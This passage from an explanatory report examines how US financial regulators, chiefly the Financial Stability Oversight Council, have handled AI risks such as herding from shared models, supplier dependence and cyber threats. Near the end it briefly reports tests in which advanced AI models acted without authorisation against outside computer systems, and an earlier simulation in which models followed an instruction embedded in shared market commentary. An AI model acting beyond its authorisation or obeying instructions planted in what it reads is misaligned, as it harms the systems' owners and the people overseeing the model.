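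The models herded more when the researchers told them to maximise profit, as a real trading firm presumably would, but they still passed up most of the chances to gain by herding. A more basic limitation is that Hansen and Lee tested only imitation, and firms that share a model can act alike without imitating each other. If forty funds each trust a "private" forecast and all the forecasts come from one model, the funds will trade together even if they ignore what the others are doing.

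Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this kind of similarity. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's response that simply corrected a wrong price. They then measured how closely the remainders matched. The importance of the match follows from a standard formula. If *N* traders' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

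(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

As more traders join, the first term shrinks because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second term stays the same. In the 100-bank example, ρ is zero if the banks use separate models and one if they all share a single model.

More capable models were more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. If that holds generally, a bank cannot avoid the problem by switching suppliers. However, the result comes from 21 pairs of only seven models, so the pairs overlap and the statistical tests may make the evidence look stronger than it is.

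Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which the true value of one asset jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. When the models had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced traders who acted at random, because the models acted alike and were right. The researchers then gave every model the same commentary, which falsely described the stated value as 25 to 30 percent too high. With only models trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of the random traders.

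This supports the Council's point about faulty data affecting many firms at once. But the commentary also contained an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models followed instructions. Real traders could also check other assets and sources.

Other simulations give conflicting results about how stable markets are when AI models trade in them. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that language models priced an asset near its true value and produced only small bubbles, though their strategies varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found strong human-like habits, including a tendency to expect recent price rises to continue, which can feed a bubble if many traders share it. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different models behave very differently in the same market, and suggests that earlier experiments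 looked stable partly because they had too little variety. These results depend heavily on which models the researchers choose.

Some forces could also keep real traders from all trading the same way. Researchers discussing algorithms that might learn to collude had argued that traders have strong incentives to differentiate their strategies, an argument that Cook (2025), then a Federal Reserve governor, noted in *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*. She also noted that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange requires its members to be able to explain and reproduce their algorithms' decisions. That could discourage them from letting generative AI place orders directly.

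Kohli's simulation suggests that shared models may not be the cause of a market-wide crash. He modelled AI agents that manage money for large numbers of clients, using real share returns from 1990 to 2022. With chatbot use as concentrated as it was in 2026, the agents' opinions varied about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients the agents had. Splitting use equally among many providers raised this only to the equivalent of about 3.5 investors, because different companies' models still tended to agree.

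Yet greater concentration did not make market-wide selling worse. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which caused crowding in particular shares. The heavy selling came from automatic rules that cut a client's holdings when prices became volatile or losses passed a limit. Adding more AI providers made almost no difference to this selling. A combination of varying the rules, spreading sales over several days and limiting how much of the trading the agents did reduced it by 63 percent.

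This is one independent researcher's model, and its results depend on assumptions about how clients and agents behave. The model fits part of the Council's argument, which included common methods as well as common vendors. Kohli also found that concentration greatly increased the damage from a single compromised provider. If he is right, persuading banks to use a wider range of AI suppliers would limit the harm when one fails but do little to stop a sell-off.

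## What the report recommended and what followed

The Council's 2024 recommendations on AI take up three short paragraphs. The Council mostly asked regulators to keep watching the technology and to learn more about it. It did not ask them to push firms towards a wider range of AI suppliers, or to do anything else that would directly reduce the dangers it had described.

### The wording in 2023 and 2024

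The table compares the 2024 recommendations with those in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023).

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitor AI so that oversight structures "keep up with or stay ahead of" emerging risks | Member agencies continue to monitor AI so that policies "are updated to address emerging risks" |
| Expertise | Financial institutions, market participants and regulators all build expertise and capacity | Agencies jointly develop expertise on the systemic risks of AI |
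| Existing rules | May apply to AI | Not mentioned |
| Cooperation at home | No specific request | Further discussion among agencies, and continued work with industry |
| Cooperation abroad | Support for the G7's cyber experts | Engagement with foreign counterparts on AI's risks and benefits |
| Benefits to preserve | "efficiency and innovation" | "efficiency" |

In 2024 the Council turned mainly to its own member agencies for expertise, which makes sense because no single bank can detect the risk from shared models that the Council warned about.

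The 2024 wording on monitoring is less ambitious. In June, Lee had told the Brookings conference that the aim was for oversight to "stay ahead of emerging risks". By December, the Council wanted agencies to update their policies to address such risks, which they could do after the harm had begun. The report "recommends" only the monitoring and "supports" the joint expertise, discussions and foreign contacts, most of which were already under way.

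### What monitoring would involve

The Council did not describe how an agency should monitor AI. A bank examiner could begin by asking for a list of the bank's AI systems that shows what decisions each one is used for, who supplied it and which base model it runs on. The examiner would need enough training to judge the answers and to notice, for example, that a supplier had tested its credit model only on data from good economic years.

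This would help with one bank, but to find shared dependence, agencies would have to collect the same information from many firms and combine it. Suppose the lists showed that 60 lenders bought credit software from nine suppliers, and that seven of the nine had built it on the same model. No single examiner would see this, but someone with all the lists could work out how much lending depended on that model and ask what would happen if it failed.

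A ransomware attack in January 2023 shows why regulators would want such lists in advance. It disabled software from the Irish company ION that 16 of about 60 registered US futures brokers used to process trades. The brokers had to match and clear trades by hand, and most of ION's services stayed down for nearly three weeks. Officials held daily calls to find out how each firm was coping. No one defaulted, partly because the brokers managed to process trades manually. A lender whose AI system failed might have more trouble if it no longer employed people who could do the work by hand.

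Regulators have closed a comparable gap in the market for repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds. They had little data on one part of this market, so the Treasury's Office of Financial Research issued a rule in May 2024 that made firms report their trades. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says the new data suggest that this part was the largest by a sizeable margin.

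In the 2024 AI section, the Council recommended no such data collection and no new rule or law. Elsewhere in the report, it supported better data on hedge funds and private lending, and asked Congress to regulate the issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

### The request to examine suppliers

The Financial Stability Oversight Council came closest to asking for new powers over AI in its section on outside service providers. It asked Congress to give the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and other relevant agencies adequate powers to examine and take enforcement action against companies that serve the firms they regulate. It noted that it had made this recommendation every year since 2015 and that the risks had "only grown".

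Federal banking regulators already examine some service providers, but the NCUA lacks the authority to examine a credit union's AI supplier. It can ask the credit union about the supplier, though a small credit union may know little about it.

The new powers would therefore help with small institutions, where the Council thought errors were most likely to spread. Examiners might still not discover a shared base model, because they might have authority over the company that sells lending software but not over the developer whose model it uses.

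### The vote on 6 December 2024

The members approved the report in a 51-minute public session. Yellen discussed AI together with digital assets, saying both could bring efficiencies but also financial risks, cyber risks and risks from outside suppliers. She called for legislation on digital assets. On AI, she said the Council "recommended" building expertise across agencies while facilitating innovation. Her wording was slightly stronger than the report's "supports", and she restored the reference to innovation that the report had dropped.

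She also recalled that the Council's secretariat had fewer than ten staff when she became chair. The agencies have many more people, but a small central staff limits how well anyone can combine what they know. Lee similarly said that agencies needed to share information and form a more complete view of the financial system to respond to emerging threats.

Stefan Jacewitz, a Federal Reserve official, then presented the report's vulnerabilities. He listed five that Yellen had already covered and went through eight others. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council minutes, AI was the only one of the report's 14 vulnerabilities on neither list.

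Hsu supported the report and named AI among the emerging risks it addressed. The minutes record no comment from him on the stopping points or shared responsibility he had proposed in June.

The two officials who wanted power over suppliers made the most forceful remarks. Todd Harper, the NCUA's chairman, called his agency's lack of authority a growing "regulatory blind spot". He said that a cyber incident at a credit union supplier in late 2023 had disrupted basic services for members in 40 states. Sandra Thompson, the FHFA's director, called the authority a critical tool for keeping the firms she regulated sound. Neither tied the request to AI. The council approved the report unanimously.

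### Was monitoring enough?

In response to the 2023 report, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told Yellen that it was "not enough to draft reports" on cloud infrastructure and AI and that "we must also act", according to Orrick's *FSOC report highlights AI, climate, banking, and fintech risks; CFPB comments* (2023). Chopra nonetheless voted for the 2024 report, and his recorded remarks that day do not mention AI. Gensler, who also voted for it, had said in 2023 that even updated guidance on model risk would not be enough.

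They argue that if firms come to depend on a few models before regulators act, changing course will be expensive, because firms will have built their systems and trained their staff around those models. The Council's experience with suppliers also suggests that a recommendation can go unanswered for a decade.

Others thought a light response was proportionate. The Council wrote that many participants in its June conference had stressed the need to balance innovation with "proportionate risk management". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, took a similar view in July 2026, though she was not commenting on the 2024 report. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch* that she was working with foreign regulators to emphasise innovation in banking, including with AI.

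The speed of change supports this side. The 2024 AI section discusses generative AI at some length but does not mention AI agents. A year later, the Council described agents as a development of the past year. A detailed rule written in 2024 could easily have been out of date before banks finished complying with it.

That is a good argument against regulating particular models early, but not against asking firms which models they use. Leaving out such a survey is harder to defend than declining to propose a rule, because the survey would not have stopped anyone from adopting AI and would have helped settle whether stronger measures were necessary.

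### What became of the requests

The Treasury published its report on the public comments, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, on 19 December 2024, less than two weeks after the Council's vote. The department recommended more domestic and international cooperation on standards, and further study of gaps in existing regulation. It wanted regulators to consider improving their risk-management frameworks and to clarify what they expected of firms, much as JPMorgan Chase's Terah Lyons had asked in June. It also told firms to check that each use of AI complied with the law before deployment and periodically afterwards. The administration that made these recommendations left office a month later.

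The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the regulators' work in *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025). It found that they mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations. It singled out the National Credit Union Administration, whose guidance on model risk was too limited and which lacked the authority to examine technology suppliers. The office recommended that the agency improve the guidance and repeated its 2015 call for Congress to consider granting that authority.

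Seven months later, in its 2025 report, the Council dropped the NCUA from its request and asked Congress to give only the FHFA the power to examine suppliers. By then Kyle Hauptman had replaced Harper as the NCUA's chairman, and he sat on the Council that approved the change. The report still says that small firms have less power to negotiate with suppliers and that supervisors "should have the necessary tools" to oversee the resulting risks. This reasoning applies to credit unions at least as well as to the large mortgage institutions that the FHFA oversees.

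In 2026, banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, and that a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. Excluding agents avoids forcing them into rules designed for credit models, but it also leaves banks with the least official advice on the systems that act with the least supervision.

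### The Council under Bessent

Bessent, who took office in January 2025, gave AI more prominence. The 2025 report replaced the list of 14 vulnerabilities with four priorities: AI, the market for US government debt, cybersecurity and bank regulation. In testimony that the U.S. Treasury published, Bessent said earlier reports had described nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability.

The title of the new AI section, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability", reflects the change in approach. Most of the section describes what AI could do for lenders, insurers and regulators. It cites estimates that generative AI and language models raise workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent. One paragraph covers most of the risks, including misuse by criminals, threats to national security and effects on jobs. The section does not mention herding or the danger that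 many firms will rely on the same model.

It does raise a risk that the 2024 AI section left out. The Council told financial institutions to manage their exposure to AI companies, whose share prices reflected expectations of strong future earnings. Even banks and funds that did not use AI could lose money if those earnings did not materialize.

In December 2025, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, said a new AI working group would help member agencies adopt AI, identify regulations that impede firms' responsible use of it, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. The 2024 group had asked whether oversight was keeping up with the risks. Its successor will still study risk, but its work now includes finding unnecessary oversight.

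At the same meeting, Bessent said that appropriate risk management mattered, but criticised a "short-sighted focus on safety at all costs", according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council minutes. He encouraged the agencies to eliminate regulations that might discourage financial firms from experimenting with AI, whereas in 2024 the Council had wanted them to update policies to address new risks.

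His argument has some merit, since a bank may avoid useful tools, such as fraud-detection software, if it cannot tell how old rules apply to them. But the Council's own evidence that existing rules were blocking AI was thin. Every participant in the Treasury's 2023 interviews had said that regulation allowed prudent innovation.

Using AI themselves has given agencies some of the expertise the 2024 report called for. One member agency used machine learning to find likely errors in firms' regulatory filings, which greatly reduced the time staff spent on manual review. Another improved its fraud detection and prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in improper payments. Officials who use AI every day will probably ask banks better questions about it, but they won't learn from this experience which banks share a supplier.

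The Council also held four roundtables with financial and technology companies. The U.S. Treasury's web page *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* lists financial stability, governance, cybersecurity and ways to create value among the topics. When the series ended in May 2026, Bessent said that the countries that deployed AI most effectively would "shape the next era of growth" (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, 2026).

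On 15 July, the members heard about the roundtables and the working group's progress. They also received a quarterly review of risks that covered AI's implications for jobs and capital markets, as well as cybersecurity, according to the U.S. Treasury. The department's summary contains no new recommendation on AI. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not list the working group as a separate item at the Council's next meeting, on 29 September. The members focused on household finances and bank regulation, and approved a budget of $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year.

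The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* describes the Council's actions under Bessent as consistent with a more "hands off" approach. However, both Democrats and Republicans raised worries about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee in September 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*.

The Council could soon have another way to press regulators. In December 2025, Skinner proposed letting members vote to send an agency a written request to address a risk. Such a request would be more pointed than a line in an annual report and less cumbersome than a formal recommendation, which the Council rarely uses. The procedure would be part of the guidance meant to replace the 2023 framework.

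Staff briefed the members that month on plans for the 2026 annual report, which the Council had not published by 5 December 2026. The Council approved each of its last three reports between 6 and 14 December.

### The Financial Stability Board's warning

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created after the 2008 crisis, took a more urgent view in 2026. In June it called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI-related risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI (the most capable models) and described the cyber risk from these models as the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system.

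Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for severe scenarios in which many firms, or technology they share, fail at the same time. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, connects the warning to recent tests at AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute in which advanced models acted without authorisation against outside computer systems. Regulators could therefore cite recent incidents for cyber risk, but they still had none for herding.

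The Council's position on cyber risk is closer to Bailey's than its AI section suggests. Its 2025 report repeats the earlier warnings about shared suppliers and AI-assisted attacks, and endorses exercises in which officials and firms rehearse for a severe attack. The Council and Bailey differ more on AI policy as a whole. Bailey asked firms to prepare for simultaneous failures, while Bessent asked regulators to remove obstacles to wider use of AI. The United States held the G20 presidency when Bailey sent his letter, and Bessent had told the Council that its main priority for the year would be economic growth and deregulation.
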